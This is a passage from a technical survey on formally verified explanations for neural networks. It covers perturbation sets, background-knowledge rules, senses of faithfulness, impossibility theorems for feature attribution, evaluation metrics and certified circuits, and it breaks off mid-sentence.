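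Their example has two components that share feature 2, which can be 0 or 1. At 0 the components contribute −2 and 3, and at 1 they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 in both cases, so fixing the other features guarantees the prediction. If each component has its own copy of feature 2, both can contribute −2 at once, and the total falls to −4. The subset of fixed features is therefore sufficient but not strongly sufficient. Interval bounds lose precision in the same way on the toy network, where they let a and b vary independently.

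Treating the copies as independent lets a program bound each component separately and then search for a smallest strongly sufficient subset. Every such subset is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, though a smaller subset may be too. Refaeli and colleagues report that, across nine benchmarks, their explanations were significantly smaller than those from standard algorithms, and their models were more accurate than purely additive ones.

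## Which perturbations belong in the set

A verifier takes the perturbation set as given. Its proof covers every input in the set and none outside it, and is valid even if the user chose the set badly. In the toy network, the choice of set changes the largest possible margin. The margin is h − 2.5, with h = ReLU(1 + d2), so if both features can move by up to r, the largest margin is r − 1.5.

| Radius r | Largest margin | Smallest sufficient subset |
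|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | empty |
| 1.4 | −0.1 | empty |
| 1.6 | 0.1 | {d2} |
| 10 | 8.5 | {d2} |

Below a radius of 1.5, no permitted change alters the prediction, so the empty subset is sufficient. Above 1.5, the smallest sufficient subset is {d2}. (At exactly 1.5, the two classes can tie.) An exact verifier would correctly certify both explanations, so two users with the same network and input but different radii would reach different conclusions about whether d2 needs to stay fixed.

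The shape of the set matters as well as its size. If d1 ranges from −100 to 100 and d2 from −100 to 1.4, the set is much larger than the one with radius 1.6, but the empty subset is still sufficient because lowering d2 never raises the margin. The radius also affects comparisons between networks. Boumazouza and colleagues used a larger radius for digits than for traffic signs, so their averages don't show which kind of image needs more pixels in its explanation.

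### What carries over to a smaller set

If S is sufficient over a set B, it is also sufficient over any subset B′ of B. Any change δ in B′ that leaves the features in S unchanged also belongs to B, so the prediction for x + δ is the same as for x.

If a change in B′ alters the prediction, it is also a counterexample in B and any other set that contains B′. Enlarging the perturbation set can therefore increase the size of the smallest sufficient subset or leave it unchanged, but cannot reduce it.

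An explanation that is minimal at one radius may not be minimal at a smaller one. In the toy network, {d2} is sufficient at every radius, because the margin is −1.5 whenever d2 is 0, but it is minimal only at radii above 1.5.

A certificate over a large set is thus the stronger claim, but it requires a longer explanation. Suppose d2 comes from a sensor that never reports more than 1.2. A radius of 2 includes values between 1.5 and 2, which the sensor cannot produce, and d2 must be in the explanation only because of these values. Even one such value would be enough to require d2, because exhaustive coverage allows no exceptions.

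### Inputs unlike the training data

Most perturbation sets let features vary independently, but real features are often correlated. In census data, anyone listed as a husband is also listed as married. A set that holds "husband" fixed and lets marital status vary contains unmarried husbands, and if the prediction changes for them, the explanation has to include marital status. Images have the same problem. When each pixel in a photograph can vary independently within a range, most of the resulting combinations are ones no camera would record.

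Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, examine the problem with using out-of-distribution inputs. They argue that if replacing features changes the output of a single trained network, the replacement is clearly the cause. For such a network, they therefore reject the common complaint that when confidence falls after words are removed, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the strangeness of the input caused the fall.

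Their own objection is that people take an explanation to reflect what the network learned from its data, but on inputs unlike the training data, the output can depend heavily on the random starting weights and the training settings. In their example, a language network learns to classify single words as positive or negative. An explanation method then replaces the word with a "mask" token and measures the change in confidence. The mask never appeared in the sentiment training data, so the network's output for it depends largely on how training happened to be set up, and every explanation depends on that output.

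The same can happen with a certified explanation. If every training example for the toy network had d2 between −1 and 1, the data would contain no information about d2 = 1.6. A second network trained from different starting weights might classify every training example the same way but change its prediction only above d2 = 3. With a radius of 2, the smallest sufficient subset would be {d2} for the first network and empty for the second.

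Hase and colleagues propose training the network on texts with missing words, so that such inputs are no longer unusual for it. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5% to 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and made the networks much more robust to missing words. The method requires control over training, and the resulting explanations describe the retrained network. Hase and colleagues also say they cannot guarantee that it entirely removes the influence of the random start.

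### Changing words

A language network first converts each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The perturbation set can be a ball around these numbers, which a verifier handles like a ball around pixel values. But almost no point in the ball is the embedding of a word. If the nearest other word is 0.8 away, a ball of radius 0.5 contains no sentence except the original, so the certificate proves nothing about any other text. A larger ball includes some real alternatives, but also many points that correspond to no text, and any of those points can force a word into the explanation.

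A substitution list gives the permitted replacements for each word, so every member of the set is a sequence of real words. Even short lists produce large sets: 20 words with eight alternatives each give 9^20 sentences, more than 10^19. A verifier can cover them all by enclosing the embeddings permitted at each position in a box. The box also contains points between the word embeddings, but a proof for the whole box also holds for every sentence the list permits, because their embeddings all lie inside it. If the proof fails, there may still be no counterexample among those sentences.

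Choosing which replacements to list takes judgement. "Poor" can replace "bad" in a film review, but "naughty" can't. The guarantee doesn't cover sentences that use a replacement missing from the list, and a list of single-word replacements doesn't cover sentences with words added or reordered. Still, readers can inspect a list and disagree with it more easily than they can with a radius in embedding space.

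### Rules that exclude impossible inputs

For tables, the most direct remedy is to write down which combinations are possible. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, call such rules background knowledge and require only that

f(z) = f(x) for every z that agrees with x on S and satisfies all the rules

With the rule "if husband, then married", an explanation that includes "husband" no longer needs "married". Yu and colleagues learn the rules from the training data by removing the class column and searching the remaining features for if-then rules that have no exceptions in the data. They then compute explanations with and without the rules. The table gives the average size of the smallest sufficient subsets for their binarized networks.

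| Dataset | All combinations | Only combinations that satisfy the rules |
|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 7.51 | 3.00 |
| compas (re-arrest) | 4.40 | 2.79 |
| lending (loans) | 4.36 | 2.49 |
| recidivism (re-arrest) | 7.01 | 4.01 |

The networks and predictions are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from covering the combinations that the rules exclude. On the income data, these combinations account for more than half of the explanation. Contrastive sets grew when the rules were applied, from an average of 1.40 features to 2.15 on the income data, because some of the smaller sets relied on excluded combinations.

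Yu and colleagues also used the rules to re-examine explanations from SHAP (an attribution method based on Shapley values), LIME and Anchors, none of which gives an exhaustive guarantee. For SHAP and LIME, they took the features whose scores favoured the prediction and checked whether these features fixed it. When the rules narrowed the perturbation set for the binarized networks, the share of explanations that passed rose from 59% to 95% for SHAP, from 8% to 48% for LIME and from 7% to 70% for Anchors. A smaller set could not have lowered these shares, but the increases are large. Whether SHAP's features are usually sufficient or often insufficient here depends on the choice of perturbation set.

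However, the rules held on average for only about 99% of test inputs, and a dataset had roughly 2,000 rules. If each of 2,000 rules fails on 1% of inputs, an average input breaks 20 rules. The failures probably cluster in unusual inputs, but an input that breaks even one rule lies outside the perturbation set. A rule can also fit a small sample by chance. In one of Yu and colleagues' worked examples, a rule says that every man listed as "not in family" is separated, which is true of the six people in their sample table but false of the population.

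Yu and colleagues partly solve this by reporting which rules an explanation uses. Their program first checks whether the explanation holds without any rules. If it doesn't, the program tries removing each rule in turn and keeps only those the proof needs. A user can then judge a handful of rules instead of 2,000. The certificate also becomes stronger, because it covers every input that satisfies those few rules, including inputs that break the others.

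### When an ignored feature becomes sufficient

Rules can also produce explanations that are misleading about the network. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if at least two of the features a, b and c are 1, and the input is (1, 1, 0). If all combinations of values are allowed, the only minimal sufficient subset is {a, b}. Yu and colleagues add the rule that a and b must both be 1 whenever c is 0. Now {c} is sufficient, because c = 0 guarantees that a and b are both 1. But c is the only feature whose value counts against the prediction, and {c} shares no feature with {a, b}.

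Something similar happens in the toy network if the radius is 2 and a rule requires d1 and d2 to be equal. Holding d1 at 0 then also holds d2 at 0, so the subset {d1} is sufficient even though d1 has no effect on the margin.

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such explanations superfluous and show that there can be a huge number of them. In one of their examples, the classifier uses only the last feature, and a rule sets that feature to 1 exactly when enough of the others are 1. With 21 features, all equal to 1, 184,756 minimal explanations omit the last feature.

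Cooper and Amgoud propose keeping an explanation only if no other explanation applies to all the same possible inputs and more. This works if the dependence runs one way. Suppose d2 can move only when d1 does. Holding d2 at 0 leaves d1 free, while holding d1 at 0 leaves only the original input, so only {d2} is kept. If d1 and d2 are always equal, however, {d1} and {d2} apply to exactly the same inputs. Cooper and Amgoud's strictest definition then keeps one of them, which may be {d1}. No comparison over possible inputs could show which feature the network uses, because that would take an input in which the two features differ, and the rule that they are equal excludes such inputs.

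The extra condition also makes explanations harder to check. Testing whether a subset is sufficient is co-NP-complete, roughly as hard as verification. Testing whether it also passes Cooper and Amgoud's comparison is Π₂ᵖ-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Π₂ᵖ contains the complements of the problems in Σ₂ᵖ, the class involved in finding smallest subsets.

### Naming the wrong class

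Some applications call for a narrower claim. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* points out that mistaking a stop sign for a "60 kph" sign is far more dangerous than mistaking it for "No Passing". In its method, ViTaX, the user names the dangerous class. ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly that class's score responds to each one, then uses binary search to find how many of the top-ranked features can vary together by up to ε. A verifier must prove that the predicted class's lowest score stays above the named class's highest score with all other features fixed.

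As the radius grows, ViTaX explanations shrink and sufficient subsets grow, because ViTaX returns the features that can vary and a sufficient subset contains those that stay fixed. On the toy network, if d2 ranks first, ViTaX returns {d2} at radius 1 and nothing at radius 1.6. The smallest sufficient subset is empty at radius 1 and {d2} at radius 1.6. (At radius 1, d1 could safely vary too, but ViTaX cannot prove this because it bounds the two scores separately.) On a convolutional network for digits, raising ε from about 0.10 to 0.22 reduced the average ViTaX explanation from 476 pixels to 238.

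This difference undermines one of the comparisons in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*. On another digit network, explanations averaged 121 pixels for ViTaX and 472 for VeriX, and the paper treats the smaller number as better. But the VeriX number counts pixels that are held fixed, while the ViTaX number counts pixels that are allowed to vary. ViTaX holds the other 663 of the 784 pixels fixed, so the two averages measure different things.

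Naming a class makes the proof easier because the verifier can ignore every other class. But a stop sign certified against being misclassified as "60 kph" could still be misclassified as "No Passing", and the paper acknowledges that its guarantee may not extend to other classes. It also offers no automatic way to choose ε. For its larger networks, it uses a bounding method that it attributes to work on probabilistic robustness, so those guarantees may hold only with high probability.

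### Sets inside the network

In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) argue that pixels are the wrong unit for explaining images to people. They define the perturbation set through the network's latent representation, the numbers it computes partway through. Their method applies to prototype networks, which compare patches of an image with stored patches from training images, called prototypes. Each prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any patch of the image, and the class scores are weighted sums of these activations.

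Such networks normally explain a prediction by showing the prototypes with the highest activations. Soria and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this with two penguin species and five prototypes. For one image, the activations are 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, and the scores are

emperor = 10·1 + 10·3 + 7·1 = 47

royal = 5·1 + 10·8 + 15·2 = 115

The fourth prototype, a royal penguin's beak, has the highest activation, so the usual explanation is "it has a royal beak". But an image with activations 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 has the same beak activation, and the network classifies it as an emperor penguin, by 137 to 115.

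Holding the two highest activations, 8 and 3, is enough to guarantee the prediction "royal". The other three activations can then be at most 3. In the worst case, the first and third prototypes reach 3 and the fifth falls to 0, which gives 95 for "royal" and 81 for "emperor". Because the scores are weighted sums, the program can calculate this worst case directly, without a verifier.

The certificate covers every image whose activations meet the condition, however much its pixels differ from the original's. Such a set is more meaningful than a ball around the pixels if the prototypes correspond to things people recognise, but Soria and colleagues acknowledge that nothing yet links the prototypes directly to human concepts. A user also has to run the network to tell whether a new image belongs to the set. The program may have to allow for combinations of activations that no image produces,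 which is the same problem of impossible inputs at a different layer.

The explanations were also long, with guaranteeing the prediction taking an average of 9 prototypes for handwritten digits, 41 for CIFAR-10 and 239 for photographs of birds. The ten prototypes with the highest activations were therefore usually not enough, and Soria and colleagues conclude that explanations this long are arguably not interpretable by people. *Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, a talk abstract, presents explanations over inputs and over latent representations as complementary. This seems right, since neither kind of perturbation set contains the other in general.

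### Every input or only plausible ones

The argument for covering only plausible inputs is that implausible ones make explanations longer and, as Hase and colleagues argue, may reveal accidents of training. A loan applicant gains nothing from learning that the decision would change if the applicant were both unmarried and a husband. Yu and colleagues add that a contrastive explanation is wrong if the change it describes can't happen.

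One argument for covering every input is that "plausible" usually means "similar to the data someone collected". Cooper and Amgoud show that a program that checks explanations only against a sample can give explanations that contradict each other. It might explain that a mouse is a mammal because it gives milk, and that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the two explanations imply opposite predictions for it. They can't both be sufficient over a set that contains the platypus, because the classifier gives each input only one class. A sample without a platypus allows the contradiction, and so would a learned rule that no egg-laying animal gives milk. Unusual inputs also matter for security, because an attacker can choose them.

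The two sides are partly asking different questions. Finding out which features a network uses may require separating features that always occur together, which can only be done with impossible inputs. Those inputs are a distraction when the question is whether a decision would stand for another real applicant. But an explanation that is sufficient over one set is also sufficient over any smaller set within it, so a user with the second question can still start with the larger set. If the resulting explanation is short enough to read, it also holds for the plausible inputs, and no rules are needed. If it is too long, the user can add rules and report the ones that the proof needed.

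## Faithfulness and why a complete search does not imply it

People mean different things by "explanation". Even if a certificate is tight and holds for the running program over the right inputs, it makes an explanation faithful only if the certified property is what the user means by the word.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. For a judge who reads a prediction of re-arrest, they suggest, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge takes it for the model's real reasoning. They also point out that nobody has a standard account of what a model's "reasoning process" is or how to compare two of them. In practice,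 researchers use "faithful" in at least three senses:

- Functional: the explanation is true of the network's input-output function.
- Predictive: a person who has the explanation can work out what the network will do on new inputs.
- Mechanistic: the explanation describes the steps by which the network computes its output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) takes this view.

An explanation can have some of these properties without the others. A printout of every weight and operation is true of both the function and the mechanism, but no reader could use it to predict anything. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite case, an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users get better at judging when to trust the model, although the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model works.

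### Two networks with the same class probabilities

The toy network shows how far the functional and mechanistic senses of faithfulness can differ. Units a and b cancel in the margin, so deleting them gives a second, simpler network with the same margin.

| | Original network | Without a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class's score | 2.5 + 2·ReLU(d1) | 2.5 |
| Other class's score | 2·ReLU(d1) + h | h |
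| Margin | h − 2.5 | h − 2.5 |

Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. With two classes, the predicted class has probability

1 / (1 + e^margin)

so both networks give it the same probability at every input, about 0.82 at (0, 0) and 0.62 at (1, 1). Any statement about class probabilities is therefore true of both networks or of neither. This includes every sufficient subset, every contrastive set and every maximum margin, at every radius. Someone who had all of these certificates for every possible input still couldn't tell whether the network cancels d1 or ignores it.

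An inexact verifier may treat the two networks differently, but not in a way that helps. With separate intervals, EVA gives d1 and d2 scores of 2 and 1 on the original network and 0 and 1 on the simpler one. With exact maxima, it gives 0 and 1 on both. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many evaluations rely on the "Model Assumption", that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. EVA therefore fails with intervals and passes with exact maxima, which is a reasonable result if faithfulness is meant in the functional sense. But a method that correctly described the wiring of both networks would also fail. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the question of the assumption's merit to later work.

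The argument doesn't depend on units that cancel exactly, which are unlikely in a trained network. Splitting any unit into two copies, each with half the original outgoing weights, also changes the network's wiring without changing the function it computes.

The difference matters when someone modifies the network. If compression reduces b's weight from 2 to 1.4, the margin becomes 0.6·ReLU(d1) + h − 2.5, which reaches 0.1 at (1, 1), so the prediction changes there. The simpler network has no such weight to change. The difference may also have legal consequences. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) quotes the official interpretation, which requires those reasons to describe the "factors actually considered or scored". If d1 were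 the applicant's age, the original network would compute with age, although no decision would depend on it. Whether the lender "considered" age then depends on whether the rule concerns the network's function or its mechanism.

### The argument that a proof is enough

Many researchers in formal explainability would say that a proved sufficient subset is faithful by construction. The explanation is a definite claim about the model, and the proof shows that it is true of the model itself, without relying on a simplified substitute or a sample of inputs. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), the claim is that the decision "will stick" even if the other characteristics were different. Soria and colleagues credit formal methods with strong guarantees that the chosen features are relevant, because the provers query the model directly. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) similarly defines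 a tool as "inherently faithful" if running the model settles whether the tool's central claim is true, even if the tool does not fully explain the mechanism. A verifier can settle such claims for more inputs than anyone could run.

The failures of the alternatives strengthen the argument. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, each 0 or 1. The model returns 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, it returns 3/2 if x2 is 1 and −1/2 if x2 is 0. Starting from the input (1, 1), the output changes if and only if x1 changes.

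A Shapley value averages how much the expected output moves when a feature's value becomes known, over every order in which the features can become known. With nothing known, the expected output is 3/4. Knowing x1 makes it 1, knowing x2 makes it 5/4, and knowing both makes it 1. The values are

x1: average of (1 − 3/4) and (1 − 5/4) = 0

x2: average of (5/4 − 3/4) and (1 − 1) = 1/4

This calculation is exact and covers every subset of features and every input, yet it assigns zero to the one feature that fixes the output. The sufficient subset {x1} is a better explanation of what fixes the output.

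The formal researchers are therefore right about the functional sense, as long as the reader takes the claim exactly as proved. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that correctness for these explanations concerns only the predicted class. In the toy network at radius 1, the empty subset is sufficient because no allowed perturbation changes the predicted class. But d2 still affects the output, since moving it shifts that class's probability between 0.62 and 0.92.

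Sufficiency is also only one of the functional claims a user might want. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), which studies networks that classify graphs, requires a faithful explanation to be both sufficient and necessary, and measures faithfulness as the harmonic mean of the two degrees. If the task is to decide whether a graph contains any edges, a single edge is a perfectly sufficient explanation. But if the graph has other edges, removing that one does not change the prediction, so the explanation's necessity is zero, and so is its faithfulness.

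In the predictive sense, the answer depends on how many new inputs match the held features. Thousands of people may match on three held columns of a table, and the user knows the network's decision for all of them in the perturbation set. De Palma and colleagues' explanations for a large digit classifier held more than half of the pixels at exact values, which hardly any other digit image would share. In the toy network at radius 2, the certificate for {d2} applies to every input with d2 = 0 but not to inputs with d2 = 0.1, even though the prediction there is the same.

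The two equivalent networks show that a complete search does not imply faithfulness in the mechanistic sense. Some researchers who work on sufficient subsets accept a version of this point. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains networks to produce such subsets along with their predictions, and acknowledges that no single definition of sufficiency can fully capture a model's internal behaviour.

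### What attributions that sum to the output cannot promise

People often read an attribution as an answer to a "what if" question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's overall survival result. Bilodeau and colleagues prove, under four premises, that such readings can be no more reliable than guessing for a large family of attribution methods.

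The attribution method must have two properties. Its scores must sum to the difference between the output at x and the average output over a baseline:

sum of the scores = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The baseline is either a single reference input, such as a black image, or a distribution, such as the training data. A baseline is necessary because, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows, scores can't sum to the raw output. A constant function with the value 5 would need scores that add up to 5 although no feature affects it. The method must also be linear, meaning that if f is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

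The baseline must give some weight to feature values outside the range the user asks about. If the user asks what happens when income changes by up to 10%, one training example with an income outside that range is enough to meet this condition.

The class of possible models must be rich enough that, for any local behaviour in question, it contains models that behave that way near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods do recover how a linear model behaves.

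Finally, there is the user's task. The user wants to know which of two patterns the model follows when one feature moves by up to δ, for example whether the output rises or falls. The user sees only the attribution and may toss a coin as well. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models with one pattern, and sensitivity is the lowest among all models with the other. The theorem states that, for every possible decision rule,

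specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a fair coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "falls" gives 0 + 1, so both total 1. No method that uses the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

The proof uses a simple construction. Suppose a model has one feature, with value 0 at the input and 1 at the baseline, so the feature's score must be f(0) − f(1). Three functions can be zero at both points even though one is increasing at 0, another is decreasing there, and the third is flat. All three get a score of 0. Changing f(1) to −5 gives all three a score of 5 without changing them near 0. By linearity, adding functions of other features to the model doesn't change this feature's score. Any score is therefore compatible with any local behaviour.

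Better computation can't solve this problem, because the theorem applies even to exact values. If a verifier proved that a feature's Shapley value lies between 0.19 and 0.21, the user still could not infer from it whether increasing the feature increases the output.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers exact Shapley values in the common version that replaces absent features with draws from the baseline. It also covers Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and needs some smoothness conditions for its scores to sum correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for Shapley values that use conditional expectations but have not proved one.

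The theorem does not cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) or LIME, because they lack the required properties. For a small enough change, though, the gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. The theorem does not cover EVA either. In the earlier example with the margin max(d1, d2) − 0.5, exact maxima give both features a score of 0 although the margin can rise by 1, so EVA's scores have no fixed total. The two zeros also show that being outside the theorem does not make EVA reliable.

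The guarantee fails in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence against the objection that trained networks are better behaved than the functions in the proof. One is an average over a very simple family, a·zⁿ − z, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline centred on zero, the sign of the attribution at z = 1 differs from the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of cases.

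The other is an experiment on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks trained on each. It used 20 test inputs per dataset and moved single features up or down by 10% of their range. It tested whether attributions revealed which direction raised the output more, and which features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

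The experiment supports the theorem but doesn't test it directly. The SHAP values were estimated from samples, and on images the software blocked out groups of pixels, so some of the failure may come from the approximation. Single pixels are also a hard case, since changing one hardly affects the output.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo that selects the reasons for refusing credit by their Shapley values relative to an approved reference applicant. Notices giving these reasons are partly meant to help applicants improve their applications. The Shapley values divide up the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the reference. If the model is as flexible as the theorem requires, these values don't guarantee that a small improvement in the top-ranked factor would help. A lender could avoid the problem by restricting the model,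 for instance so that a higher income never counts against anyone.

### Testing the user's question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is to decide what the user wants to know and run the model to find out. To check whether a feature affects the output, a program can sample values of that feature near x and answer "yes" if any of them changes the output by more than a threshold ε. If the output never changes faster than L times the input, n runs give

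specificity = 1

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

When the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, for example, 50 runs have a 99.5% probability of detecting a feature that matters. The theorem doesn't apply because the user sees the outputs directly, not a summary that sums to a total. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a watermark of ten pixels would need roughly 20,000.

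A verifier can answer the same kind of question without sampling. In the toy network, it is provable that moving d2 by up to 1 cannot change the prediction, and an exact verifier would never get such a question wrong. Exhaustive coverage therefore gives a faithful answer when the certified property is the one the user asked about, but it may not when the software certifies a different property.

### Metrics that stand in for faithfulness

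Early work on attribution mostly judged heatmaps by eye, which favours maps that look right. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomisation tests that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. One gradually replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains the network on random labels. If the heatmap stays much the same, it depends on the image and not on what the network learned. Failing a test is strong evidence against a method, but passing is only weak evidence that the method is faithful. For example, EVA with interval bounds would normally pass the weight test on the toy network, because new weights give new bounds, yet it ranks the irrelevant feature first.

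Researchers now mostly use numerical metrics such as Deletion, Insertion and μFidelity, which measure how replacing pixels changes the output. Because they measure only outputs, these metrics test functional faithfulness at best, and their results depend on which output they use. In the toy network, replacing d1 can change the predicted class's raw score but never its probability, while replacing d2 can change the probability but never the raw score. A metric that uses only one of these outputs therefore misses the effect of either d1 or d2.

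The replacement value, also called the baseline, matters just as much. For the linear score 2·x1 + 3·x2 at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.5, replacing x1 with black (0) lowers the score by 1.2 and replacing x2 lowers it by 1.5, so Deletion favours explanations that rank x2 first. Replacing x1 with mid-grey (0.5) lowers the score by 0.2 and replacing x2 doesn't change it, so Deletion favours the opposite ranking. Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. With black as the replacement, the best methods include Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion. With added random noise, the best are plain gradient saliency and SmoothGrad.

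They found the same instability in a large image classifier. On more than 2,000 photographs, the Deletion ranking of more than 15 attribution methods changed substantially with the replacement. Insertion rankings were much steadier across 11 replacements, but this is worrying because Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and 80% of its score accumulates while the image is still far from normal inputs. It therefore favours methods that bring the image back to something familiar in few steps. Thomas Fel, the first author of the EVA paper, also co-wrote this study. The EVA experiments used random replacement values, so EVA's lead on Deletion may not carry over to other replacements.

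Some metrics are close to circular. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that some metrics resemble the inner workings of the methods they judge, and so mainly measure that resemblance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) mentions a metric that checks whether attribution scores sum to the change in output. Methods designed to have this property pass trivially. The property is also one of the two that the impossibility theorem requires, so a method can score perfectly and still guarantee nothing about "what if" questions. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that optimises the Insertion and Deletion curves directly. A high score on those curves then shows that the optimisation worked, but it shows faithfulness only if one already accepts the curves as a measure of it.

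### Whether the metrics agree

Shanklin and colleagues compare eight criteria and sort them into three groups:

- Correspondence: the scores should match the changes in output. "Faithfulness correlation", which follows the same recipe as μFidelity, belongs here.
- Dependence: disturbing the named features should change the output, as in Deletion.
- Retained support: the named features should be enough to keep the output, as in Insertion.

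Faithfulness criteria from different groups can provably rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the review "good, not bad" a positive probability of 0.9. The word "good" alone also gets 0.9, while "not" alone gets 0.5. Deleting "good" lowers the probability to 0.7, while deleting "not" lowers it to 0.4. A criterion based on how well a word alone preserves the output therefore ranks "good" higher, and one based on how much the output drops when the word is deleted ranks "not" higher.

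Shanklin and colleagues conclude that such criteria test different claims, rather than measuring one quantity with different errors, and that the purpose of the explanation has to determine which claim matters. This seems right for criteria based only on outputs, the only kind they compare. On this view, a proof that a subset is sufficient is an exhaustive test of retained support and establishes little about the other two groups.

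*DocXEval* (2026) compared how different metrics rank explanation methods for models that process documents. Several metrics correlated strongly with one another, including faithfulness correlation, a measure of sufficiency and an averaged form of Deletion, while two others correlated with none of the rest.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests something closer to the predictive sense. It builds a predictor from the explanations and measures how well it matches the network on new data. Across all datasets and models, the resulting ranking of explanation methods had a correlation of 0.63 with the faithfulness correlation metric and 0.12 with infidelity, which penalises scores that mispredict changes in output. Within a single dataset, model and data split, where a user would choose between methods, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.43. The degree of agreement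 therefore depends on how the results are pooled.

Agreement among the metrics would not prove that they are valid. Schuster and Boge point out that explanation methods may all give the same wrong explanation, and the same concern applies to metrics. Several of the metrics that agree in *DocXEval* remove features and measure how the output changes, so they may share the same faults.

### Tests with a planted answer

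A better test uses images for which the right explanation is known in advance. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on cluttered backgrounds from the "Where's Waldo?" picture books, so that only the shape determines the class, and takes the shape's location as the correct heatmap. This removes the background as a shortcut, but the test still relies on the assumption that the network uses the region where the shape is. A network might tell a square from a circle by one corner, and a faithful heatmap would then mark only that corner and score lower as a result.

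*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by one small edit to test whether attributions identify the internal features that the edit affected. It measures the probability that an affected feature gets a higher score than an unaffected one, so 0.5 is chance. SHAP reached 0.79 when the edit inserted something but only 0.52 when it removed something, and no other method did better on removals. The same method can therefore look useful or useless depending on which edit a researcher chooses, so a single test of this kind is weak evidence about a method in general.

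These two studies evaluate attributions. Evaluating the metrics themselves requires explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful, so that a researcher can count how often a metric scores the faithful one higher. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this for natural-language explanations and obtains the known cases by editing the model instead of the input. Editing the model gives direct evidence about what it relies on, which no set of input-output tests could provide for the two toy networks.

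## Certified circuits inside the network

The toy network and the simpler one without units a and b differ only internally, so no proof about class probabilities can distinguish them, but proofs about internal components might. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained network runs. They often explain a behaviour by a circuit, a subset of the network's components (neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads) that supposedly produces it.

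### How researchers test a circuit

Researchers test a circuit by patching, which means overwriting the activations of every component outside the circuit while the circuit itself runs normally. The replacement values may be zeros, each component's average activation, or activations recorded on another input. If the output barely changes, the circuit counts as sufficient for the behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit's error as the share of test inputs on which its output differs from the full network's.

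Such a test samples both the inputs and the replacement values, so the circuit may fail on ones that were not sampled. The result also depends on which output has to match. For the toy network with its original perturbation set, suppose overwritten units are set to zero.

| What the circuit must reproduce | Smallest circuit |
|---|---|
| The predicted class | empty |
| The predicted class's score, 2.5 + 2b | {b} |
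| The margin, 2a − 2b + h − 2.5 | {h} |
| Both scores | {a, b, h} |

Each circuit reproduces the network's output exactly at every input in the set, so more testing on that set would not distinguish them. Circuit {b} matches even though it omits h, the only unit that responds to the feature that affects the margin.

### Putting the circuit and the network in one query

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace both kinds of sampling with proofs. A verifier normally analyses one network, so they join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a larger one, which they call a siamese encoding. They certify two properties.

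For input robustness, both halves receive the same input z, which ranges over small balls around a few reference images. The overwritten components stay at a constant, which is zero in the experiments. The verifier has to prove that

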